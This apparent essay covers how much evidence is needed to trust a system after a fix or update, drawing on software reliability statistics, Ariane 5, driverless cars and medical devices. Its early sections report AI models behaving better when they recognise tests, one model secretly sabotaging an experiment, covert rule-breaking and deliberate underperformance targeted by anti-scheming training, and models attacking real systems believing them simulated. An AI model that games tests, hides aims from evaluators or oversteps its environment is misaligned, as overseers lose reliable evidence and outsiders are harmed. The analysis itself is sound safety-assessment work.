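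In a final trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 from before most of its safety training. The best result scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. In this trial the agents had used the audit as their target, so the 65% may be too high.

The method needs failures that people already know how to measure. In the rest of safety research, checking an answer takes judgement. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated work there could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe model. Chen and colleagues avoid much of this problem by fixing the tests in advance, but somebody still has to decide whether the tests capture the failure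 that matters. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which most released models undergo.

Still, the favourable results here and at Anthropic are hard to dismiss as memorised answers, because researchers in both studies compared trained models with untrained ones and found improvement on tests that looked different from the training. A developer should be able to show this kind of evidence before claiming that training has removed a failure in general. These results don't show whether the models knew they were being tested.

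### When a model recognises the test

A model could behave well in every test, including the held-out ones, and still misbehave in real use if all the tests shared a feature that real use lacked, just as a driver might slow down only near speed cameras. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator did not consider its own results reliable.

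The UK's AI Security Institute measures models' awareness of being tested in two ways in its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). It counts how often a model mentions a test without prompting, and it asks the model to tell records of tests from records of real use. The second measures only an ability, and a model that can spot a test may still behave no differently in it.

The institute also collects records of real tasks to find out whether models recognize a test by its task or by its surroundings. Better engineering can make the surroundings more realistic. The task is harder to disguise because some dangers arise only in high-stakes work that nobody yet gives to AI models, so a well-informed model could reasonably treat such an assignment as a likely test.

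Suppose a retrained model misbehaves in 1% of test runs. If it recognises the test in 80% of runs and never misbehaves in those, it misbehaves in 5% of the others. If users' requests never look like tests, 5% is the better forecast of how often it will misbehave with users.

However, researchers can't simply sort the runs by whether the model mentioned a test, because it may recognise one without saying so, and the runs in which it says so may differ in other ways. In 12 of its 20 runs of the laboratory scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro suggested that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. Lynch and colleagues rightly give little weight to such small numbers, but these results don't support the idea that recognising a test always improves behaviour.

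Changing a model's awareness of being tested while keeping the task the same is more informative. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that when Hua and colleagues did this in 2025 by altering a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, the model behaved more as it would in ordinary use. If a retrained model still behaves well after such a change, recognising the test probably does not explain its improvement.

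In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then tested the models in situations unlike the training. Covert actions became much rarer but did not disappear. The researchers found that awareness of being tested also made covert actions less likely, so they could not attribute the whole decrease to the training.

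Developers can at least avoid making the problem worse. When Chen and colleagues' agents worked on larger models, the researchers rejected any training method that made a model more likely to recognise a test. Otherwise the agents could have raised their scores by producing models better at spotting audits.

A model might do well in tests but fail after release, either because it relies on some accidental feature of the tests or because it has an aim that it hides while being watched. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that nobody can distinguish these two causes by observing behaviour within the tests. The causes need different remedies. More varied training may correct a reliance on accidental features, but it might only teach a model with a hidden aim to recognise more kinds of test. Looking inside the model or observing it in real use can add evidence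 that the tests can't provide.

A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one, and in 2026 this led to real harm. Three Claude models attacked outside systems during hacking tests. Anthropic says they had been through their normal safety training, although they were running without the filters and monitoring that the company adds for the public. According to Anthropic's report, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python code. Believing that nothing was real probably made these models more willing to hack, as they had been asked to do, whereas a model that behaves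 better when it thinks it is being tested would have been safer under the same false belief.

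## How long a fixed system must run without failing

Regression tests, held-out variants and adaptive tests check for failures that people already have in mind. But a fix may introduce a failure that nobody has thought of, or the system may have had other faults all along, like the counter in the Therac-25. Engineers can look for these by giving the new version ordinary work and counting how many times in a row it succeeds. If the run is long enough, a high failure rate is unlikely, whatever fault might cause it.

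Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues call this operational testing in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (1998), and contrast it with debug testing, in which testers look for bugs. Debug testing may find more bugs, but it doesn't give a sound estimate of the repaired program's reliability, because testers choose inputs that users may rarely supply. A thousand passes on specially chosen hard cases therefore can't count towards a failure-free run.

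### The basic rule

Let p be the probability of failure on demand. The system handles one demand correctly with probability 1 − p. If the demands are independent, it handles n in a row correctly with probability (1 − p)^n.

Suppose p, the probability of failure on each demand, is one in 1,000. The system will complete 1,000 demands without a failure 37% of the time, so a run of that length is weak evidence that p is lower. The chance of a run without failure first drops below 1% at 4,603 demands, where 0.999^4603 is just under 0.01. It would be smaller still if p were higher. Engineers who see 4,603 demands without a failure can therefore claim 99% confidence that p is below one in 1,000. For other low targets, the number of demands needed for the same confidence is about 4.6 divided by the target rate.

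NASA flew 87 safe shuttle flights between the two accidents. By this rule, that record gave 99% confidence only that the chance of losing a shuttle on each flight was below about one in 19.

"99% confidence" means that a system no better than the target would pass the test at most 1% of the time, not that a system that passes has a 99% chance of being better than the target. Suppose the target is one failure in 1,000 demands, and 1,000 systems take the test. If 990 of them fail at exactly that rate and ten never fail, about ten of the 990 will pass by luck, along with the ten perfect ones, so about half the systems that pass will be no better than the target. To say how probable it is that a particular system is better, an assessor needs some belief about it before the test starts.

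### After a failure and a fix

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, considered how many demands a system should have to complete without a failure after a fault has been found and repaired. The question arose for a nuclear reactor's software protection system, which had the same target as the system at Sizewell B, one failure in 1,000 demands. Separately from the licensing process, the utility offered to run the system through 5,000 simulated demands without a failure, slightly more than the basic rule requires. If the system failed once, the regulator would not accept it until engineers had removed the fault, however good the other results were.

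One proposal was to treat the repaired system as new and repeat the same test. Littlewood himself had called this approach conservative in 1996. Restarting the count discards the system's earlier successes, which makes the test seem strict, but it also discards the evidence from the failure. A failure on the third demand, for example, suggests that the failure rate is high, perhaps because the developers were careless or the design is too complicated.

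Littlewood and Wright kept the information by using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about p, called a prior, and updates it with each result. To represent ignorance, they used a uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each success multiplies the weight on a given value of p by 1 − p, and each failure multiplies it by p. After n demands without a failure, the probability that p is below one in 1,000 is 1 − 0.999^(n+1). That probability reaches 99% at 4,602 demands, one fewer than the basic rule requires.

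A failure shifts weight towards higher values of p, and the system needs more successes to shift it back. Only the totals matter, not the order of the results. To reach 99% again, the system must have completed 6,635 demands in all if it has failed once, 8,402 if it has failed twice, and 10,041 if it has failed three times. Subtracting the demands already completed gives the length of the next run. After one failure, the repaired system needs 6,634 more failure-free demands if it failed on the first demand, 5,635 if it failed on demand 1,000, and 2,033 if it failed on demand 4,602, when it was about to pass.

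If the system fails on demand 1,200, the repaired system must complete 6,635 − 1,200, or 5,435, demands without failing. (Littlewood and Wright print 5,335, a subtraction error.) If it then failed after another 2,500 demands, the total would be 3,700, and the next failure-free run would have to be 8,402 − 3,700, or 4,702, demands.

Treating the repaired system as new is not always cautious, because this calculation requires a longer run than the original test if the failure came before demand 2,033.

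Retesting until the system passes can be much more misleading. A system that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing each attempt at the original test, but nearly a 10% chance of passing at least one attempt in ten. If its owners restart the count after every failure, they will see 4,603 consecutive clean demands after about 99,000 demands on average, even if they never fix anything. At one simulated demand a minute, that takes about ten weeks, after which they could truthfully report a perfect run. A system that fails once in 500 demands would need about five million demands, so restarting mostly helps systems that narrowly miss the target. Still, anyone told of a clean run needs to know how many runs came before it. Under Littlewood and Wright's rule, every failure raises the total number of demands required, so a bad system may never pass.

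### Asking whether the system will survive

Littlewood and Wright had doubts about this rule as well. Being 99% sure that p is below one in 1,000 leaves a 1% chance that it is higher, possibly far higher, so they warn against treating such a system as though p were known to be one in 1,000. A regulator's real concern is whether the system will fail on any of the demands it is likely to meet, for instance in the next year.

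With a uniform prior, a system that has handled n demands without failing will handle the next m correctly with probability (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 4,602 such demands, that probability is 99% for the next 46 demands but only 82% for the next 1,000.

Their second rule sets the target in these terms, for example a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands correctly. A system that has not failed still needs 4,602 demands without a failure. A system that has failed once needs 9,229 demands in all, and one that has failed twice needs 13,855. The total doubles after the first failure because, with a uniform prior, the expected failure rate is the number of failures plus one, divided by the number of demands plus two. One failure doubles the numerator, so the denominator must also double to keep the rate the same.

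The table compares the number of further clean demands the repaired system needs under each approach.

| First failure came on demand | Treat as new | 99% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000 | 99% chance of surviving the next 46 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,602 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 4,602 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

Under the survival rule, the run after a failure must always be longer than the original test, even if the failure came on the last demand. Littlewood and Wright recommend this rule for safety-critical systems. The same calculations work for systems that run continuously, with hours in place of demands.

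The survival rule also protects better against a bad fix, because it always requires the repaired system to run without failing for at least as long as the original test. Under the confidence rule, a system that failed on its 4,602nd demand must complete only 2,033 more without failing. If the fix left it with a failure rate of one in 1,000, it would pass about 13% of the time.

### What the calculations assume

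Both rules assume that the fix leaves p unchanged. This is pessimistic if the fix worked, but Littlewood and Wright defend it because nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to the failure rate. Some faults cause failures so rarely that removing them hardly lowers that rate. If the fix didn't work, a regression test should reveal that.

The assumption is too optimistic if the fix introduced a serious new fault. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge this problem but don't solve it. Frankl and colleagues point out that engineers usually identify a fault by the change that made the failure stop, and assume that the change caused no new failures. Past failed fixes in ordinary software make that assumption risky, and are a good reason to require at least 4,602 failure-free demands after the last change, even if the confidence rule allows fewer.

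The test demands must also match the operational profile. For the reactor, engineers listed types of emergency, such as a broken pipe that leaks coolant. They then chose the details of each case, such as the size and position of the break, at random according to how likely each was.

For the delivery robot, a run without failures in one town could be much weaker evidence of reliability in another. If the sun is low on 1% of demands in the first town, 4,603 demands will include about 46 with low sun. Forty-six successes give 99% confidence only that the robot fails on fewer than about one in ten low-sun demands. In the northern town, where the sun is low on 20% of demands, that would allow an overall failure rate of nearly one in 50, about 20 times the one in 1,000 that the same run supported in the first town.

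Testers also have to notice every failure. If they miss half of them at random, 4,603 demands with no observed failure support only a failure rate of at most one in 500. For the reactor, the parties agreed that they could tell whether the system had handled each simulated emergency correctly. It is much harder to be sure that one language model can tell whether another's replies are failures.

#### When one demand affects the next

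Independence was a reasonable assumption for the reactor because demands are rare and the system restarts between them, so little carries over from one demand to the next. In many other programs, earlier inputs affect later behavior.

Daniels and Tudor (2022) think this makes such calculations unsuitable for most software. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, they describe a program with a counter that can hold numbers only up to 65,535. It works correctly 65,535 times and is then certain to fail. Another program can't handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run without failing for 35,040 hours, until the end of 28 February 2020, and fail the next day. They add that running a million copies for an hour each does not show that one copy will run for two hours.

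These examples are a strong reason not to take any long run without failures at face value, but a weaker reason to doubt a well-designed test. If testers set the program's clock to a random date for each demand, 4,603 demands would include about three leap days. To catch the counter problem, they would have to run each copy for as long as users do. But as Daniels and Tudor say, people may not know which features of the environment matter. Testers who had never thought about leap years, for example, would have no reason to change the clock.

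In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) worked out what happens if the assessor merely suspects that the results are not independent. They used conservative Bayesian inference, which computes the worst conclusion consistent with the test results and the few beliefs an assessor can defend. In their examples, the assessors began between 60% and 83% confident that the system met the target of one failure in 10,000 demands, and thought there was a 5% chance that successes tended to cluster.

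At first, their confidence rose with each demand the system handled without failing, much as it would have if they had been sure of independence. But then it peaked and began to fall towards zero.

This odd result makes sense if the run is far longer than even a good system should manage without failing. A system that fails once in 20,000 demands easily meets the target, but it should still fail about 50 times in a million. If it never fails, something may be wrong with the test. Salako and Zhao suggest that the demands may be too easy or that the checker may be missing failures. A bad system could pass such a test indefinitely, so a longer run wouldn't help rule it out.

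The fall in confidence to zero is a worst case, in which all the doubt is placed on systems that miss the target. Preliminary results suggest that the problem is much smaller if the assessor has some reason to think the software has no faults, since faultless software would also run forever without failing. When Salako and Zhao assumed that clustering was impossible, confidence kept rising. It therefore makes sense to spend some testing effort on checking the test itself, for example by adding known failures to see whether the checker catches them.

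#### Missing details and starting beliefs

Records of real use often lack important details. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a hypothetical safety monitor in a driverless car. The monitor can fail by intervening when it should not or by missing a danger. The paper compares an assessor who knows which type of failure occurred with one who knows only that the monitor failed.

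With no failures, an assessor who took the type of failure into account and one who ignored it needed the same number of clean decisions to reach 95% confidence. After one failure, their requirements could differ. In one example, the monitor failed after about 900 billion clean decisions. The assessor who considered the type of failure then needed about ten trillion more to regain 95% confidence, roughly 1,000 times as many as the other. In another version, no finite number was enough for that assessor, who had been unable to rule out that a good monitor would never make one of the two types of mistake. When the monitor made that mistake, the worst interpretation was that it could not be a good one.

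The figures are illustrative, and the targets are far stricter than any test could establish. Salako and Muhammad also say that their results apply only between significant software updates. But they show that leaving out a detail can make an assessment too optimistic even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

The uniform prior may also be too optimistic. It commits the assessor to an exact probability for every range of p, however narrow, even though it sounds like an admission of ignorance. In an earlier paper, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) replaced it with probabilities for three ranges: up to one in a million, from there to one in 10,000, and above that. They gave each range the same probability as the uniform prior does, but assumed the worst case within each range.

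For a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 demands, the number of clean demands needed rose from 4,602 to 46,861. With one failure, the total number of demands needed rose from 9,229 to 52,320. If the middle range extended beyond a failure rate of about one in 4,600, no clean run after a failure would be long enough. The failure rules out a perfect system, and in the worst case the lowest failure rate still possible is the top of the middle range, which is too high for the target.

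An assessor who can justify narrower ranges will get figures closer to Littlewood and Wright's, so the tenfold increase is not a correction that applies to every test. It shows how much of the apparent strength of 4,602 failure-free demands can come from the assessor's starting belief rather than from the demands themselves.

### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

A modest target of one failure in 1,000 demands requires 4,603 simulated demands, which take just over three days at one a minute. A target of one in a million requires about 4.6 million, or nearly nine years at that rate. A hundred simulators running at once could finish in about a month, but they would all share any mistake in the simulation. Engineers would need to be extremely sure that the simulator includes every situation that could cause such rare failures.

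The problem is worse for systems that run continuously. Littlewood and Strigini show that if an assessor starts out knowing nothing about a program's reliability, and the program then runs for some period without failing, it has about an even chance of running that long again without failing. To have an even chance of running for a billion hours without a failure, it must first have run for a billion hours without one, which takes about 114,000 years. The target for aircraft flight controls is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and the basic rule requires 4.6 billion hours without a failure for 99% confidence that a system meets it.

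A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met that target would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the target isn't absurdly strict. The fleet would fly about 100 million hours in that time, which is far too little to confirm that it met the target.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't get around the limit. Littlewood and Strigini examined failure data from tests of a military-style command and control system whose developers made repairs as failures occurred. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost 12-fold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later repairs remove faults that cause failures less often, and the system improves less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once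 in 5,000 years of running. Eventually, another fix may be as likely to make a system worse as better.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they found that standard statistical methods would require impractically large amounts of testing for software on which lives depend, and that models of how reliability grows with repairs could not avoid this.

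An assessor who starts with strong confidence in a system can reach a reliability claim with less testing, but that confidence needs its own evidence, such as the record of an earlier version. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if an assessor can test for only 1,000 hours and wants to claim an even chance of a million hours without a failure, the assessor must already believe almost all of that claim before testing begins.

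The developers' past successes usually aren't enough to show that a new system meets its reliability target. If an assessor starts with no knowledge of a development method and then sees it produce ten sufficiently reliable systems in ten attempts, the probability that the next will also be reliable enough is 11 in 12. That leaves about an 8% chance that it won't be, even if the new project is just like the old ones. A long test without failures helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude that such targets require.

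Civil aviation guidance sets no numerical failure rate for software and relies on good development practice, which Littlewood and Strigini argue falls far short of the assurance needed. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to get it from separate protection systems.

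## What the old system's record says about the new one

When testing alone can't establish a low enough failure rate, an assessor can turn to the record of an earlier version. If the old system ran for years with few failures, an improved version of it seems to be at least as reliable. That conclusion requires the old record to be as good as it looks and the new system to be no worse under the conditions it will actually meet.

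### The guidance software of Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. The system's design, especially its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4, which had flown without this failure.

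Part of the software aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On earlier Arianes, this let the launch team restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds, without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the developers left it in, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

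The software calculated a value that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed, then converted it from a 64-bit number into a 16-bit whole number, which can't be larger than 32,767. Ariane 4 never built up enough horizontal speed in its first 40 seconds for the value to reach that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value became too large. The software treated this as an error and shut down the unit's computer.

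The rocket carried a backup unit with identical hardware and software, which had failed for the same reason about a twentieth of a second earlier. An identical backup protects against random breakdowns, because two units rarely break at the same moment, but not against a software fault in both units, since both go through the same flight. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

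The developers had looked for this type of error and found seven values that might become too large. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these either had a physical limit or a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against a flight path. The companies involved had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's path out of the unit's specification.

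A test on the ground would have exposed the fault. Engineers could have put the unit on a turntable and fed it signals that simulated Ariane 5's planned acceleration, but nobody did. In simulations of the whole flight, they replaced both units with software models. They had planned to use the real ones, but decided against it in 1992, partly because they considered the unit already fully qualified. The board accepted their technical reasons, but saw a "definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit. When investigators ran the unit's software with the actual flight data, it failed just as it had on the rocket.

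Another hundred successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the problem, because none would have reached the speed that triggered it. The unit lacked a statement of the conditions under which it had worked. The board thought such statements should be mandatory for critical equipment, since someone could then have compared the unit's limits with Ariane 5's flight path. The corrective measures in ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) include switching the alignment function off after lift-off and simulating real flight paths on the unit's electronics.

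The European launcher failed in 1996 after the flight changed but the unit stayed the same. It failed again in December 2002, this time after a change to the rocket. Universe Today's *Ariane Inquiry Board Submits its Findings* (2003) reports that an upgraded Ariane 5 went off course and was lost along with two satellites worth €600 million, apparently because of a leak in a cooling system. The inquiry asked for changes to the nozzle of the new Vulcain 2 engine that drew on experience with the Vulcain 1. It also wanted engineers to find out whether ground tests could simulate the loads of a real flight, according to Times Higher Education's *Arianespace Flight 157*.

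### What confidence in an improvement is worth

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out how much an assessor can conclude from believing that a new system is no worse than the old one. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs, such as "I am 90% sure that the new system is no worse", and the method finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the worst result.

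Suppose the assessor knows the old system's probability of failure on demand, pA, and has confidence c that the new system is no worse. If the new system is no worse, the most pessimistic possibility is that it is no better either and fails with probability pA. If it is worse, the assessor has said nothing about how much worse, so the most pessimistic possibility is that it fails every time. The expected probability of failure is therefore at most

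c × pA + (1 − c) × 1, which equals 1 − (1 − pA)c.

If pA is one in 10,000 and c is 90%, this comes to 0.00009 + 0.1, or about 10%. That is a thousand times the old system's failure rate, and nearly all of it comes from the assessor's 10% doubt. An old system ten times as reliable would hardly change the result. To lower the worst case to one in 5,000, twice the old rate, the assessor would have to be 99.99% sure that the new system is no worse.

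The calculation allows for a one in ten chance that a careful revision will fail on every demand, because it uses only what the assessor has said, and the assessor hasn't ruled this out. No sensible engineer believes the chance is that high, and a few tests are enough to rule it out. The table uses Littlewood and colleagues' formulas to show the new system's worst-case expected probability of failure after different numbers of clean tests, when the old system fails once in 10,000 demands.

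| Clean tests of the new system | 90% sure it is no worse | 99% sure it is no worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 99 |
| 10 | 1 in 260 | 1 in 2,200 |
| 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 7,300 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 7,200 | 1 in 9,600 |

The worst case improves quickly because tests soon expose a very bad system. After 100 clean tests, the most damaging possibility left is a system that fails about once in 100 demands, often enough to matter but rarely enough that it could easily have passed. An assessor who is 99% sure gets about as much from 100 tests as one who is 90% sure gets from 1,000.

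The old system's record lowers the expected failure rate after 1,000 clean tests. With Littlewood and Wright's uniform prior, that rate is about one in 1,000. With the old record and 90% confidence, it is at most one in 7,200.

However, the worst case never falls below the old system's rate, no matter how many tests the new one passes. "No worse" includes "exactly as good", and a system that fails once in 10,000 demands always has some chance of passing a long test. This is a serious limitation when people replaced the old system because it failed too often. The delivery robot failed on one demand in 900, so even certainty that the patched robot is no worse only supports a rate of one in 900. The company would do better to split the record by lighting. The old robot failed on one demand in 10,000 without low sun, so the company could use that figure for those conditions and test the patch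 separately in low sun.

Assessors don't know the old system's exact probability of failure. Suppose they are 99% sure that it fails on at most one demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. In the worst case the two doubts add up to 11%, so the new system's expected probability of failure before testing is about 11%. Ten tests without a failure reduce it to about one in 195, and 1,000 reduce it to nearly one in 1,000. The old system's record may also give the number of failures but not their types. Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible combination of types and using the worst result.

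An assessor can claim a failure rate below the old system's by giving some probability to the old system having no faults. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, a 50% belief in this lowers the worst-case probability of failure after 10,000 clean tests from about one in 1,000 to one in 27,000. But an assessor can't hold this belief if the old system has already failed because of a design fault.

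### How sure anyone can be

Littlewood and colleagues know of no case in which an assessor has quantified confidence that a new system is no worse than the old one, and they chose the figures in their examples arbitrarily. For a bug fix, they suggest 50% as a cautious value, because programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. Counts of failed fixes support a higher value. If 10% to 25% of fixes to large programs are wrong, the other 75% to 90% leave the program no worse. Some of the wrong fixes also leave it no worse, because an incomplete fix may just leave the old fault in place.

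The type of change also matters. Adding an independent safety check to an otherwise unchanged system gives good reason to expect an improvement, although the check could interfere with the rest of the system. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a replacement part can meet its specification more reliably than the old part and still make the whole system less reliable, if the specification doesn't describe what the system needs.

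Improving one part of a system can also make the whole system less safe, if another part handles the new mistakes less well than the old ones. Suppose a car's driving software makes a dangerous mistake in one situation in 100, and a separate monitor catches 99% of these mistakes, so the car fails in one situation in 10,000. Developers then retrain the software until it makes a mistake in only one situation in 500. If the remaining mistakes are unusual ones, and the monitor catches only half of them, the car now fails in one situation in 1,000, which is ten times as often as before. Someone who looked only at the software's record would wrongly conclude that the car had become safer.

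### Why the old record is an optimistic starting point

An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might use the old system's whole distribution of likely failure rates as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues show that this is too optimistic after some clean tests, even though it gives the new system no credit for being better.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that an assessor thinks the old system is equally likely to be good, failing once in 100,000 demands, or poor, failing once in 1,000. The developers then make a change that would improve a poor system to one failure in 10,000 but leave a good system as it was, so the new system is certainly no worse than the old one. The new system passes 10,000 tests without a failure.

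An assessor who uses the old distribution will almost rule out the poor system, which would have had about one chance in 22,000 of passing all 10,000 tests, and will expect a failure rate of about one in 100,000. But the change has replaced the poor system with a mediocre one, which has a 37% chance of passing them all. The correct expected rate is about one in 28,000, more than three times as high.

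The improvement also made the new system's remaining weakness harder to detect, so passing the tests is weaker evidence than it would have been for the old system. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the estimate from the old distribution and the worst-case estimate both start at one failure in 1,000. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the old distribution gives an expected rate of about one in 112,000, while the worst case is one in 38,000.

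This matters especially for fixes, because the faults that remain are often the ones a clean run is least likely to reveal.

### When a driverless car gets new software

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply conservative Bayesian inference to driverless cars. They ask how far a car would have to drive without a death to give 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of US human drivers in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. The RAND Corporation had earlier calculated a distance of 275 million miles, using only the miles driven as evidence.

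Zhao and colleagues also take into account how confident the company was in its car before road testing. If the company has grounds to be 90% sure that its car is 100 times safer than a human driver, it needs only 69 million miles without a death, compared with 476 million if it is 10% sure. Grounds for being 90% sure might come from a simple safety system that engineers can check thoroughly.

Suppose the car has driven those 69 million miles and then gets a major software update. If the company is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full and the new version needs no more testing for this claim. If it is 99% sure, the new version must drive about 19 million miles without a death. If it is 80% sure, it must drive about 170 million. (Zhao and colleagues once describe this last claim as being 100 times safer than humans, but the calculation uses the human rate.)

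It seems odd that a car which is probably an improvement should need more than twice as many miles as the original did. The reason is that, in the worst case consistent with an 80% confidence, there are three possibilities before any driving:

- There is a 70% chance that both versions are 100 times safer than a human driver.
- There is a 10% chance that both just miss the human standard.
- There is a 20% chance that the old version is almost perfect and the new one just misses the human standard.

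The old version's miles without a death make it less likely that both versions miss the standard. Only the new version's own driving can rule out the possibility that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is worse, because an almost perfect old version would also have driven those miles without a death. Beyond a certain point, a longer record without deaths for the old version increases the distance the new one must drive, because it makes an almost perfect old version more likely.

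The company also started out 90% confident that the old car was very safe, but it expressed no such confidence directly about the new one. If it has equally good grounds for confidence in the new car, it should say so and use them in the calculation. Otherwise, the calculation depends on a comparison with the old car, which is weaker than direct evidence about the new one.

Waymo's fleet was driving two million miles a week in autumn 2025. At that rate, 170 million miles would take more than a year and a half. Waymo changed its cars' software at least twice between August and November of that year. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list discussion, a researcher on the 2020 study writes that strong claims "remain hard to prove" and that how confident people are after safe driving depends heavily on how confident they were before it.

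#### Moving a record from winter to summer

A change of conditions creates the same problem as a change of software, and Littlewood and colleagues believe that their results apply to both. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a driverless car that has operated safely in a city through autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer. They object to the usual practice of accepting the old evidence either in full or not at all.

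In one example, an assessor wants to show that a car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios. The assessor is 80% sure that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in each half of the year. The assessor is also 90% sure that the car does no worse in summer than in winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, confidence in the claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%, as would about 120 more failure-free summer scenarios.

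That makes eight old scenarios worth about one new one, but this ratio doesn't apply generally. The figures are illustrative, and the car itself doesn't change. The benefit of the old record also levels off, so a million winter scenarios would not replace 120,000 summer ones. The comparison of difficult scenarios depends on how complete the list of difficulties is. An assessor who counted rain and darkness but not children playing in the street could wrongly conclude that summer was safer, much as Ariane's engineers overlooked horizontal speed.

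### Rules that accept comparison with a predecessor

Some regulators accept comparison with an older system as evidence of safety. In the United States, the maker of a new medical device can use a simplified route to market, known as 510(k), by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. French railway law requires a system to be at least as safe after a change as it was before, a principle known as "globally at least equivalent".

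The French rule compares a system with the one it replaces, often on the same line and with the same trains. Littlewood and colleagues consider such a replacement one of the better cases for using the old system's record, because the job and surroundings stay the same. An American device maker, however, may compare its product with another company's, which other hospitals may have used on different patients.

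The main criticism of substantial equivalence is that it shows a device to be like an older one without showing that either is safe. The older device may never have had thorough trials, and nobody may have kept a reliable count of its failures. A newly cleared device can also become the basis for clearing the next, so small differences can add up over several generations. If an assessor is 90% sure at each of five steps that the new device is no worse than the one before it, the five 10% doubts could add up to a 50% chance that the fifth device is worse than the original.

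*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that modify themselves, addresses the same problem. Adding up the measured gains from each version to the next requires a margin for error at every step, but comparing the latest version directly with the first requires only one. A device maker could likewise test its new product against the original as well as its immediate predecessor.

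The main defence of the American rule is that most new devices are modest changes to familiar ones. Demanding full trials for each would be slow and expensive, and patients would have to use the older version in the meantime, even if the new one fixed a known problem. Years of ordinary use can also reveal failures that a trial of a few hundred patients would miss. This defence is convincing when the older device has a long, carefully kept record in the same use. Without such a record, the older device's failure rate is unknown, so equivalence to it is little evidence that the new device is safe.

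Developers could make the same argument for AI models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of an updated language model whose two predecessors have been used safely for over a year. The new model does at least as well on their safety benchmarks, so its developers infer that it is safe. In another example, developers compare a completely new model with widely used ones such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Both arguments depend on how well the benchmarks represent real use, but the second is weaker because the safety record comes from models that other companies trained and monitored.

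The old system's record also supports claims about the new system only in the respects in which the two have been compared. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, require a separate justification whenever someone transfers a claim from one object to an "equivalent" one. Equal benchmark scores are not enough to justify that transfer for a language model, as the rise in extremist content from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 showed.

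## Independent examination and the safety case

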